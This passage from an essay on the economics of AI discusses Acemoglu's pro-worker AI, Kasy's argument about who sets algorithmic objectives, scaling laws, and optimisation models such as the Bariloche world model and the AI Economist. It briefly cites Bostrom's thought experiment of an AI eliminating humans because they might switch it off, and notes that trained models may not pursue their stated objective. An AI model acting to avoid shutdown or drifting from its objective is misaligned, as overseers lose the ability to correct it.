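A more serious doubt is whether people will get the new tasks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier machines each did one kind of work, so people displaced by a calculator could learn something it couldn't do. An AI with general skills might take over new tasks as soon as they appeared, and L would never recover. Acemoglu answers that people and AI will each keep an advantage somewhere because their intelligence differs in kind: people reason from a few examples and learn from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months makes a human advantage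 in computer-based work harder to count on, but it doesn't refute Acemoglu, because the index covers only existing kinds of freelance work.

### Whether the gains go to owners of capital

Labour's share of American national income has fallen over several decades. Somers reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo blame automation and expect the decline to continue unless companies invest in a different kind of AI.

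The fall in labour's share fits their model, but it began long before ChatGPT, so it can't show that today's AI is responsible. A common measure of labour's share is employees' pay and benefits as a proportion of gross domestic income. This counts chief executives' pay as labour income but leaves out what self-employed people earn, including the freelancers whose work the Remote Labor Index tests. Gross income also includes the money firms need to replace worn-out or outdated equipment. Computer chips become outdated quickly, so a boom in data centres can raise the share that doesn't go to workers without making shareholders richer by the same amount.

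Studies of employment try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations whose tasks it can do with occupations where it can do little. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those occupations may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the end of a hiring boom in software, for example, could explain part of the decline.

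If AI is keeping young people out of jobs exposed to it, the harm may grow over time. OpenAI says its GDPval benchmark shows where AI can take over routine work and leave people more time for judgement. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* objects that beginners learn by doing routine work, as junior lawyers do when they spend years drafting memos. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves money now, but all employers may be short of experts later.

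Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings together became 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved toward cheaper freelancers. Some of the gains presumably went to clients, who are not always rich. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it is compatible with the UCLA results, since some freelancers can prosper by using AI while others lose work to it.

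Acemoglu's argument concerns how developers design AI, and none of this research isolates the effect of design. The studies compare jobs that AI affects strongly with jobs it affects little, and every worker in them faced much the same AI products. To test Acemoglu's claim, researchers would have to give some employers a tool built to produce finished work and similar employers an equally capable tool built to advise their staff, then compare jobs, wages and profits. A few large firms could run such a trial, but it would miss the new occupations Acemoglu hopes for, which would take years to appear and might appear elsewhere.

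### Cheaper services, flexible tools and taxes

One reply to Acemoglu is that replacing experts helps people who can't afford them. A tenant facing eviction who can't pay $361 for a professional's work may be able to pay 76 cents for an AI's. The lower price turns her need into effective demand, even if no one set out to serve the poor. GDPval compares the AI with an experienced professional, while the tenant's alternative is no help. But mistakes matter more for her because she can't pay an expert to check the answer. When GPT-5 lost to the human expert, graders rated its work catastrophic about 3 percent of the time, meaning that using it would be dangerous or harmful. Most often, they thought it was usable but weaker than the expert's. Newer models do better. Still, a poor family may have more need of cheap child care, which cheap text can't replace.

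Another reply is that the same model can assist workers or replace them, so a developer has little control over which it does. A freelancer can use Claude to finish a project in half the time, or the client can use it and never hire her. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, wants technology to make incomes more equal but complains that he can't tell from their paper what pro-worker AI is. If software lets nurses make diagnoses that only doctors could make before, it makes nurses' skills more valuable and doctors' less so, and patients may care more about the shorter wait. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that the effects of technology on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no planner in Washington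 can foresee.

These objections weaken the case for any scheme that requires officials to certify products as pro-worker, but they do less damage to the claim that design makes a difference. Acemoglu's 2023 slides propose language models that show their sources and the reliability of each answer, and let people question the reasoning. Such features are very useful to someone who will use the answer in her own work, but useless to a client who just wants a finished logo. Both benchmarks mainly reward the finished product. A benchmark could instead measure how much better or faster professionals work with a model than without it, as Patwardhan and colleagues' cost formula begins to do.

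*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Acemoglu and his co-authors, suggests nine policies that also rely mostly on incentives. They include investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition law, and intellectual property rights for workers whose expertise goes into AI. A government that pays for much of its country's schooling and nursing can influence what developers build through what it buys, and it can choose a tool that teachers find useful without having a perfect definition.

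Governments could also leave the technology alone and tax the gains. In the numerical example, automation costs workers $75 and brings the owners of capital $125. A 60 percent tax on the owners' extra income would repay the workers and leave the owners $50 better off. As with the patient who goes blind because another can pay more, compensation helps only if somebody pays it. Acemoglu doubts that anyone would pay it for long. He argues that good jobs did more than redistribution to spread prosperity in the twentieth century, and that a democracy in which most people have no meaningful work may not survive to keep the taxes in place. His model is the Nordic countries, where industry-wide agreements fixed wages for each job, so a firm that raised productivity kept the profit and had good reason to invest.

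A reply in the Boston Review forum compares this to a climate policy that cuts emissions without preparing for a hotter world. If attempts to redirect AI fail, people will need an income and a place in society that don't depend on a job. The reply also questions Acemoglu's assumption that people without "meaningful employment" lack a social purpose. The daughter looking after her father is a clear counterexample, since she has a purpose but no wage. New tasks for paid workers would not raise her income, but a tax on the gains from automation could pay for a carer's allowance.

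## Kasy's argument that owners of data and computing power choose the objective

Acemoglu wants companies to build a different kind of AI, but the companies would still decide what to build. Maximilian Kasy, an Oxford economist who also works on the theory of machine learning, thinks this is the central problem. The title of his book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) adapts Marx's "means of production" and refers to the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires.

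1. An AI system maximises a measurable objective that somebody has chosen.
2. People want different things, so whatever a system maximises, some people gain and others lose.
3. Whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective.
4. Firms control most of the inputs, and firms aim at profit.

It follows that AI will serve profit wherever profit conflicts with other people's welfare, unless those people gain some control. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024), which contains an earlier version of the argument, also includes the moral premise that somebody has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses to judge whether a system is good for society.

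### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Engineers often explain the harm AI does as a mistake, either because the system optimised badly or because somebody gave it the wrong number to optimise. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that has to make as many paper clips as possible and eventually gets rid of human beings because they might switch it off. Researchers call this the problem of value alignment.

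Kasy thinks most real disputes arise because an algorithm's owners want something that is bad for other people. Some employers use software to filter out job applicants who seem likely to join a union. The software's critics would not be happier if it made fewer errors. The same is true of software that picks people to deport or houses to bomb. Spring's *The Means of Prediction* quotes a passage of the book in which Kasy writes that an algorithm can do exactly what its owners want and still cause a dispute for this reason.

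Facebook's feed fits this description well. Zuckerberg was willing to reduce the spread of false posts only if the company lost little of the engagement it was aiming for. The hospital algorithm fits less well. Its objective was certainly at fault, because more accurate predictions of cost would not have helped the patients it overlooked. But the hospital and its critics both wanted to find the sickest patients. They disagreed about using cost as a proxy, and switching to a better one meant giving up almost nothing. Kasy supports his claim about most disputes with examples, and a different selection of examples would make mistakes look more common.

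Kasy also considers mistakes of measurement. In the 2024 paper he draws on a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employer who pays for the measurable part of a job gets less of the rest. Unmeasured consequences likewise have no effect on what an algorithm chooses, and this matters more the better the algorithm optimises. Kasy concludes that there may be many settings where people should not use powerful optimisers at all. He sounds more relaxed on Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's podcast *Not Inevitable*, where he says that "optimization by itself doesn't mean much" and that everything depends on what people optimise. The paper's position is more careful, because some consequences can't be measured whether a company or a council of citizens chooses the objective.

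### Two people who want a loan

Suppose a lender earns 10 when a borrower repays and loses 100 when a borrower defaults. Applicant A repays with probability 0.95. Applicant B, who has less savings, repays with probability 0.88. The lender's expected profits are

A: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

B: 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100 = −3.2

The lender breaks even at a probability of about 0.91, so it accepts A and rejects B. Suppose the loan is worth 5 to A, who could have used savings instead, and 20 to B, who needs it to repair the van she works from.

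| | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to A | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Loan to B | −3.2 | 20 | 16.8 |

The ranking reverses, although the predictions are the same and the lender has made no error.

Adding up the gains is a simple example of a social welfare function, a rule that combines the gains and losses of different people into one judgement of how well a society is doing. Economists write it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where Vᵢ measures how well person i is doing. When a decision changes everyone's welfare by small amounts dVᵢ, the change in social welfare is

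dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ

The welfare weight ωᵢ is how much an extra unit of welfare for person i counts. The table gives everyone a weight of 1. Kasy calls this very anti-egalitarian when the units are money, because a euro for a billionaire then counts as much as a euro for someone who is starving. If B is poorer than A and B's gain has a larger weight, the case for lending to B is stronger.

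Kasy also works backwards from decisions to the weights that would justify them, which he thinks reveal who has power. If the lender's gains have a weight of 1 and a borrower's gains have a weight of ω, the loan to A scores 4.5 + 5ω and the loan to B scores −3.2 + 20ω, so B scores higher once ω is above about 0.51. A lender that has money for only one loan and gives it to A is acting as if a borrower's gains mattered at most about half as much as its own. If it has money for both and still rejects B, the implied weight is below 0.16.

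The example overstates what markets get wrong, because the lender could charge B more. An extra charge of 3.64 if she repays would cover the expected loss and still leave her 16.8 better off, so both sides should agree to it. But laws may cap the charge, and higher charges can push borrowers into default or attract riskier ones. Even if the deal goes ahead, B pays more than A because she has less. Lending to her at A's price would avoid that, but shareholders, other borrowers or taxpayers would then bear the loss, and the welfare function should include them too.

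Kasy criticises common tests of algorithmic fairness on the same grounds. One of these, predictive parity, requires that accepted borrowers from two groups repay at the same rate. A lender that could foresee every default would pass this test even if it rejected nearly all of one group, because everyone it accepted would repay. Kasy would instead assess how the decisions affect people's welfare.

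That question has no purely technical answer. Somebody must decide whose welfare counts, and whether that includes foreigners, future generations and animals. They must also decide whether to measure welfare by income, by the options people have or by how satisfied they are. Kasy acknowledges that the framework rules out some moral views, such as the libertarian view that any outcome of voluntary exchange is just.

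### What scaling laws imply about cost

The lender needs only a modest model. Language models need far more data and computing power, and researchers have measured how much they improve as these inputs grow. They call the resulting formulas scaling laws. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, discusses one that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted in 2022:

L(N, D) = L₀ + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

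L is the model's average loss when it predicts new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of text it learned from. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and a and b are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, since a small model is too simple to capture every pattern. The third shrinks with more text, which makes the model less likely to learn patterns that occur only by chance.

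Both exponents are small, so progress is expensive. A developer needs 7.7 times as many parameters (2 to the power 1/0.34) to halve the second term and 11.9 times as much text to halve the third. The computing required is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the avoidable loss takes about 91 times as much. If the first model cost $1 million to train, a model with half the avoidable loss would cost $91 million, and halving it again would cost $8.3 billion, assuming constant computing prices.

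Kasy thinks these laws started a race for scale in about 2020, because companies concluded from them that clever algorithms alone would not be enough to win. OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and had spent much of it on computing. Kasy writes that nobody outside business can compete any longer. That is nearly true of the largest models, since companies produced nearly all the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

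The formula also implies something less helpful to his argument, which is that diminishing returns make it very expensive to lead but much cheaper to stay close behind. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power ends up with about 42 percent more avoidable loss, but the gap in total loss is much smaller. With the constants DeepMind estimated, L₀ is 1.69, so if the leader's total loss is 1.94, the follower's is about 2.04, only 5 percent higher.

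Scaling laws therefore concentrate control only if small differences in quality are worth a lot, as they sometimes are. A system that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent. A customer who wants long tasks done may pay far more for the slightly better system, but one who wants letters drafted probably won't.

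### Why owning your data gives you little control

Kasy argues that giving people rights over their own data, as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, largely does, is a poor check on the power of data companies, because machine learning uses data from some people to predict things about others. For example, a health insurer could pay volunteers for their medical records and learn which easily observed traits are linked to a disease. It could then raise premiums for everyone with those traits, including people who refused to share anything.

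Even perfect confidentiality wouldn't prevent this. Computer scientists have a strict standard called differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. For two databases X and X′ that differ by one person, a procedure M must satisfy

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. If ε is 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely. The volunteers then have almost nothing to fear from taking part, but the insurer can still learn the pattern, because the pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. Each volunteer gains from the payment, and people at high risk may end up worse off as a group. Economists call these effects on other people data externalities, and Kasy compares them to carbon emissions.

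People may also have little choice about sharing their data. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends who stay. Kasy calls such platforms "artificial natural monopolies", because their owners could let users contact people on rival services, as telephone companies do, but prefer not to.

This part of his case is stronger than the part about scaling because it doesn't depend on how expensive the largest models are, and because it explains why individual consent and consumer choice would not be enough even in a market with many competitors.

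### Giving the people affected a say

Kasy doesn't expect managers or engineers to choose better objectives out of goodwill, because a company that depends on advertising revenue has to sell advertisements. He writes in the book that people who want change need "strategic leverage over the profits of the actors who control the means of prediction". Employees can strike, customers can leave, journalists can embarrass a company, and governments can tax, fine or sue it. Kasy also favours a basic income, partly because people who can afford to leave a job have more bargaining power. He suggests that unions think of it as a strike fund paid for by taxes.

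In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), Kasy proposes two kinds of law. The first would make anyone who runs an automated decision system disclose its objective, much as companies publish their accounts. The second would let the people affected help choose the objective, perhaps through randomly selected citizens' councils like the one that debated abortion in Ireland. He also suggests liquid democracy, in which people vote on each question themselves or lend their vote to anyone they trust, and can take it back at any time. He would have parents and teachers decide what a school's software is for, and employees decide whether AI should automate their jobs or make them more interesting. He isn't calling for governments to nationalise OpenAI.

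Disclosure would be easy, but it might reveal little. UnitedHealth openly called its hospital software a cost model, and Facebook announced that it would promote "meaningful interactions". In both cases, the trouble became clear only when people looked at the results. In a 2024 paper, Kasy asks unions, civil society groups and public officials to measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A disclosure law would be much more useful if it required companies to give these groups the data to do so.

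Shared control would do more, but it wouldn't end the conflict. If a council told the lender to accept anyone with at least a 0.85 chance of repaying, B would get her loan, but somebody would have to cover the expected loss of 3.2. If the council added it to A's charges, A would want to know why. Kasy would say that A and B should at least be able to argue about it, which they can't do when the lender decides alone.

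### Competition, open models and law

David Autor's review of Kasy's book, also called *The Means of Prediction* (2026), asks why AI needs a political theory when breakfast cereal doesn't. People who dislike a cereal don't buy it. Autor finds an answer in the book's analogy with enclosure, the process by which English landowners turned common fields into private property. AI companies have taken text, pictures and music that people put online for others to enjoy, and used them to build products that may replace those people. Autor accepts that the originals are still there, but calls this practically meaningless for an illustrator whose customers now use a machine. He adds that small farmers lost out from enclosure even though it made farming more productive.

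The economist Sendhil Mullainathan disputes the idea that a few firms control AI, calling the market "a free-for-all" in *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't. If he is right, that weakens Kasy's claim about concentration, but not his claim about conflict. Competition protects customers, and many people affected by AI are not customers. When a firm sells scoring software, its customer is the lender, not B. Ten competing lenders would each expect to lose 3.2 on her at the going price, so all ten would turn her down.

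However, this defence of Kasy describes a conflict that isn't specific to AI, since a bank manager with a paper ledger would have turned B down too. Autor notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether his argument is about corporate power in general rather than AI. AI does make some difference, because it applies one objective to millions of cases and someone has to write that objective down. In *The people’s AI?* (2025), her review of the book, the economist Diane Coyle thinks this could force hidden assumptions into the open or hide them further, and she isn't sure which to expect.

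Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the claim that whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the parameters of some of their language models, which lets other people run and retrain them. Kasy says that owners' values enter most explicitly in the later stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text, and cites Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which began to produce far-right and antisemitic posts. But adapting a finished model costs far less than building one, so a union or a hospital can train an open-weight model toward its own objective without owning a data centre. They still depend on a company being willing to publish its model. Open weights also don't help Facebook's users, who would need their friends to switch platforms with them even if a better algorithm were available elsewhere.

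Law also limits what owners can choose. Steamboat owners kept their boats after 1852 but had to make the boilers safer. Kasy's own remedies rely on this kind of limit, since a boycott or a disclosure law would be pointless if control of the inputs fully determined the objective. A more defensible version of his claim would be that owners choose the objective within limits, often loose ones, set by customers, workers and the law.

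### When majorities choose badly

Autor expects some readers to greet Kasy's faith in democracy with "derisive eyerolls", given the state of Western democracies. One of Kasy's own examples supports their doubts. He suggests that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement should disclose that its software maximises deportations, so that people can debate whether they want that. But the agency answers to an elected president, and many voters do want it.

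Kasy would reply that the people affected should decide, and that a national election every four years is a poor way to let them. This leaves open who counts as affected. Migrants facing deportation can't vote, and their neighbours disagree about them. Kasy hopes decisions will be less partisan in schools, workplaces and local police departments. That seems likely for a school's software, but less so for the police.

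Majority voting also doesn't necessarily increase social welfare. If a proposal gives two people a gain of 1 each and a third person a loss of 10, it passes by two votes to one and total welfare falls by 8. Another of Kasy's arguments for democracy is that people benefit from governing themselves, whatever they decide. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help the third person, who needs a right that the other two can't vote away, which in mathematical terms would be a constraint on the objective.

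### Chatbots and the limits of a stated objective

In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) argues that Kasy's framework suits systems that make predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan or who should be hired, better than systems that write text or act on their own. Kasy holds that the public mainly needs to know what a system is trying to achieve and what information it uses, and can leave the inner workings to engineers. Tao objects that a network may learn something other than its stated objective, for instance by relying on a misleading pattern in the data, and that publishing its code or parameters won't reveal this.

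The objection is strongest for chatbots. Someone who learns that a chatbot was trained to predict text and please its raters still has little idea what it will tell a voter about an election. The objection also applies to Kasy's dismissal of stories in which machines escape human control. He told the Stone Center that this couldn't happen because "it's all about a number that some human picks". Developers do pick the number used in training, but the trained model doesn't necessarily optimize for it. Conflict between people is a real problem, but it doesn't rule out the danger of losing control of machines.

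Tao also worries that chatbots and fabricated videos may damage public debate. Citizens' councils work only if their members can find out what is true and tell whether they are hearing from real people. Kasy could answer that this danger makes it more urgent to control such systems, but it also makes control harder to establish through debate.

In his 2026 brief, Kasy also doubts that language models will improve much further. He argues that developers have already used most of the available text, and that newer methods bring some improvement but can't overcome the shortage. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply during 2026, so this view is out of date. Kasy himself mentions a way around the shortage when he explains that programs mastered Go by playing against themselves, which let them produce as much data as their computing power allowed. Language models can practice in a similar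 way on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, without any new human text.

Kasy's main argument doesn't depend on these doubts, because the choice of objective matters more as systems become more capable. But faster progress may weaken the people he relies on to change that choice. If models learn more from computation and less from human writing, bargaining power shifts from the people who supply data to the owners of chips. Engineers may lose power too, because threatening to strike works only while companies need them, and AI is getting better at their work.

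## Models built to maximise life expectancy and equality

Kasy's remedies concern who chooses the objective, but they don't address what happens when a computer pursues a humane one. Two teams have tried this in simulations. In the 1970s, a group in Argentina had a program divide the resources of whole continents to maximise life expectancy. From 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce had a program set taxes for a handful of simulated workers to maximise a mixture of equality and income. Neither model has been used to govern people. In both, the results depended heavily on how the researchers turned a humane goal into a formula.

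### A reply to *The Limits to Growth*

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It used a computer model to argue that the world was running into physical limits and, according to IDRC's *Catastrofe o nueva sociedad*, that only slower population and economic growth could prevent disaster. IDRC, a Canadian development agency, paid for the reply.

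Latin American researchers had discussed the American model at a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. They objected that the catastrophe had already happened to most of humanity, in the form of hunger, illiteracy, bad housing and early death. The Bariloche Foundation, a research institute in Argentina, agreed to build a model from their point of view. Amílcar Herrera, the project's director, published it with Scolnik and colleagues in *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976). He had presented the reasoning at a 1974 conference, recorded in IIASA's *Latin American World Model*. He compared the new warnings with those of Malthus, whose theory of scarcity had suited the ruling classes of nineteenth-century Britain. Herrera thought the real obstacles were social and political, above all the unequal distribution of power between and within countries.

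The team did not claim to be neutral. They wanted to know whether the world had the means to support a society that shares goods equally, produces for need instead of profit and has no private ownership of land or factories. They did not try to explain how such a society would come about.

### Five sectors and one objective

The model divides the world into four regions (the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia) and each region's economy into five sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods such as machinery, and everything else. A sector's output Q depends on its capital K and the wages W that it pays:

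Q = K^a × W^(1−a)

The number a lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, doubling a sector's capital while wages stay the same raises output by only 41 percent, so putting everything into one sector soon stops being worthwhile.

For each simulated year from 1980, a program allocates capital and labour among the sectors. Planners usually had such programs maximise gross national product (GNP), a country's total output, but Herrera and colleagues wanted a measure of how people live. They considered maximising the satisfaction of basic needs, which they set at 3,000 calories and 100 grams of protein a day, a house for every family and twelve years of schooling, but they would then have had to decide how many school places were worth one house. Life expectancy at birth gave them a common measure, since they could value houses and school places by how much each lengthened people's lives. They also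 considered it everyone's right to live as long as is biologically possible.

The team fitted equations to statistics from many countries to predict life expectancy from food, housing, school enrolment, urbanisation and the kinds of work people do. They warned readers not to mistake these correlations for causes. But moving money from houses to schools because the equations predict longer lives makes sense only if the correlations are causal.

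The program also had to meet every basic need at least as well as in the year before, normally keep investment at or below 25 percent of output, and give the sector for everything else at least about 45 percent.

### Results by region

Herrera and colleagues assumed that everyone would have equal access to the goods that meet basic needs. They also worked out how long Latin America and Africa would take to meet those needs if incomes stayed as unequal as they were in the 1960s.

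| Region | Basic needs met | GNP per person at that point (1960 dollars) | Date if incomes stayed unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | Almost at once | – | – |
| Latin America | 1992 | $809 | 2043 |
| Africa | 2008 | $559 | 2046 |
| Asia, main run | Never | – | – |
| Asia, higher crop yields | 2020 | $506 | – |

These dates were based on the assumption that every government would adopt the policy in 1980, so they were not forecasts. According to *Limits of development refuted from the South*, the foundation publicised the model intensively abroad, but the model was later forgotten.

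The delays in the last column come from simple arithmetic. In the more developed part of South America, the poorest fifth of the population received 4 percent of all income, compared with the 20 percent they would have received under equal shares. To give them the same amount without redistribution, average income would have to be five times as high, which would take Latin America another fifty years. This is a strong argument against waiting for growth to reach the poor, but the model somewhat overstates it by assuming that people would work just as much however much of their pay went to others.

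Asia failed to meet its basic needs in the main run because it ran out of new land to cultivate by 2010 while its population kept growing. It succeeded when the team assumed yields of six tonnes a hectare instead of four. In another run, technological progress faded out by 2000. Latin America still met its basic needs, but the economies of Africa and Asia collapsed. Herrera's claim that the obstacles were political instead of physical therefore depended on continued technological progress.

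### Where maximising life expectancy went wrong

In the failed run for Asia, people in 2040 had hardly more food than in 1960, but their calculated life expectancy was 66.7 years, compared with about 48 in 1960, because they had more schooling and better housing. It stayed high after 2040, even though the food supply fell below what people need to survive. The team had fitted the equations to countries where people ate enough to stay alive, and had set no minimum for food. A planner who trusted the equations could therefore have kept calculated life expectancy high by building schools during a famine. The team ended the run in 2040 because the figures after that were meaningless.

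Nordhaus (1975), in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, had warned of a similar danger after seeing a preliminary version of the model. The American economist, who later won a Nobel prize, agreed that the basic needs of the poor should come first. His objection was to using life expectancy as a proxy for everything people value. Suppose that welfare depends on the length of life l and its quality q:

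welfare = 0.8 log l + 0.2 log q

Suppose also that society can reach any combination for which l² + q² = 1. The best choice is l = 0.89 and q = 0.45. A planner who maximises length alone chooses l = 1 and q = 0, which makes life 12 percent longer but removes all its quality. Nordhaus called this a "long but miserable life". He pointed out that length and quality may rise together while nobody is controlling development, so length can look like a reliable proxy until somebody optimises it. This is another example of Goodhart's law, here with a target that few people would call selfish.

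The program also maximised life expectancy one year at a time. If a society lives on a fixed stock of resources, that policy uses up the whole stock in the first year. Nordhaus suspected that limits on investment and consumption were there to prevent this. The final version supports his suspicion. Investment in Latin America rose to its ceiling of 25 percent in 1986 and stayed there until the end of the run in 2060. In 2000, the share for "everything else" in Africa was 45.4 percent, almost exactly the minimum. The team had chosen both limits by judgement, so the results depended less on the optimisation than they seemed to. Herrera and colleagues explained that they had considered minimising the time to reach the desired life expectancy, but that the calculation would have taken too long even on the fastest computers.

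Nordhaus also complained that the team gave no margins of error, which mattered because the results were so sensitive to assumptions. In the preliminary version, which assumed no technological progress, Africa and Asia declined unless rich countries gave them 2 percent of their own output in aid. The 1976 version assumed some progress, and the same aid made little difference to when the two regions met their needs.

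### Taxpayers and a tax-setter that learn together

Redistribution is harder if people respond to it by working less. The AI Economist, a program by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), takes this response into account. Four simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The most skilled earns 22.2 coins for a house and the least skilled 11.3. A neural network controls each worker and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise that worker's utility. Utility rises with the worker's coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before, and falls with the amount they work. The least skilled workers learned on their own to gather materials and sell them to the best builder.

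Another network sets the taxes and learns to maximise social welfare. At the start of each of ten tax years it chooses a rate for every income bracket, and at the end of the year the four workers share the revenue equally. Learning therefore happens at two levels. The workers learn while taking the taxes as given, and the tax-setting network learns from results that depend on what the workers have learned.

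Training the workers and the tax-setter together is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Workers that have not yet learned to earn much may also stop working because the effort and taxes outweigh their income. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort first, then taxes. Tax rates were random at first, so that the workers could learn to respond sensibly to almost any rates before the tax-setter began to optimise them.

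### Equality multiplied by total income

The tax-setter's main objective is equality multiplied by total income. Zheng and colleagues derive equality from the Gini index, a standard measure based on the differences between every pair of incomes. For two people with incomes x₁ and x₂, it comes to

equality = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| / (x₁ + x₂)

| Incomes | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
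| 30 and 50 | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 30 and 30 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Total income is a fifth lower in the second row than in the first, but the score is three times as high. Multiplying by total income also prevents the tax-setter from making everyone equally poor, as in the last row. That outcome would be ideal if only equality counted. But the second and third rows have the same score, because the score for two people is always twice the lower income. This is so even though one person has 20 less in the third row and nobody has more.

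With four people, the formula is equivalent to a sum of their incomes weighted by rank: 2 for the poorest, 4/3 and 2/3 for the next two, and 0 for the richest. These are welfare weights in Kasy's sense. Extra income for the richest worker counts only if taxes pass some of it on to the others. Many people would accept this, but it is more radical than the phrase "trade-off between equality and productivity" suggests. The formula also ignores how hard anyone works. Zheng and colleagues used a second objective that does lower the score for effort. It averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to those with low incomes.

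### Comparison with standard taxes

Economists often calculate ideal tax rates with a method that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It relies on elasticity, which measures how strongly people's earnings respond when they keep more or less of each extra coin. If extra income for the rich has no weight, a simple version for the top bracket is

rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity, and a is larger when there are fewer very high incomes. If a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 36 percent and an elasticity of 3 gives 14 percent.

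In a second paper called *The AI Economist* (2021; final version 2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues first tested the program in an economy where 100 workers each make one decision and do not affect one another. The learned taxes closely matched those from Saez's method, which is known to be correct in that case. In the game with trade, the learned taxes did better than Saez's.

| Version of the game | Gain over Saez: equality × income | Gain over Saez: weighted utility |
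|---|---|---|
| Four workers, 2020 | 16% | – |
| Four workers, 2021 | 12% | 8% |
| Ten workers, 2021 | 8.6% | 2% |

Saez's method falls short here because it assumes that one person's response to taxes does not affect anyone else. In the game, a higher rate on large incomes makes the best builder buy less wood and stone. Prices then fall, and the poorest workers earn less even though they don't pay that rate. A conventional statistical estimate put the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to taxes, at about 0.87, but Saez's method produced the most welfare when it was set to about 3.

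The learned schedule for four workers set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on income from 160 to 510. The workers learned to exploit schedules of this kind by earning more in some years and less in others. Someone who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays the high rates on 222 coins in total, while someone who earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays them on only 121. The learned taxes still beat the others after the workers began doing this. But Zheng and colleagues admit that they have no intuitive explanation for the schedules, and the schedule recommended in the 2020 version was different, with a higher top rate than the standard schemes.

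Zheng and colleagues also had people play the earlier game online for money. With human players, the learned taxes did about as well as Saez's on equality and income, and better on weighted utility. The 16 percent advantage on the main objective therefore largely disappeared, even though people were playing the game the program had designed its taxes for. The researchers say that the results are not ready for use in real policy, and that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and justify it by appealing to the computer's authority.

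### Learned economic policy since 2025

More recent programs use a language model to set taxes. The one in *TaxAgent* (2025) achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model proposed tax rates for a simulated population and adjusted them based on the results. Its schedule was far better than the American one, but a systematic search through possible schedules produced about 10 percent more social welfare. Saez's formula also did slightly better than the language model in a setting where the formula is exactly right.

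The two results are hard to compare because the simulated economies differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the chosen welfare function and on people behaving only in ways the model includes. Nobody in the simulation can emigrate, hide income or lobby for an exemption. A language model may find good taxes more conveniently than the earlier networks did, but the same limitation applies.

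### A country as the experiment

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, ask what would happen if such a system worked. They imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and lets an AI system set taxes for that purpose, including what is taxed, the rates and the exemptions. The system tries out different rules on real taxpayers and keeps adjusting them based on how people respond. This would avoid the weakness of a simulation, since the system would learn from the people it taxes, but it would also make them experimental subjects.

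Mökander and Schroeder aren't recommending this. They call the political consensus highly unlikely, and even Sweden lacks the necessary data on every transaction. They use the example to separate two kinds of complaint about AI in government. Some systems do harm because they fail, for instance by misjudging one group of people more often than another, and better engineering can help. Others raise concerns because they work "too well" as instruments of what Weber called rationalisation. Mökander and Schroeder have three objections to the imagined tax system, and none of them depends on a malfunction:

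- It shuts out political values other than equality, such as individual freedom.
- It overrides citizens' sense of what they owe one another, because it treats them as sources of revenue.
- It weakens self-determination, because it learns how people behave and uses that knowledge to shape what they want.

They acknowledge that the last problem is not unique to taxes, and that these tensions are older than computers.

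### How much depends on the machine

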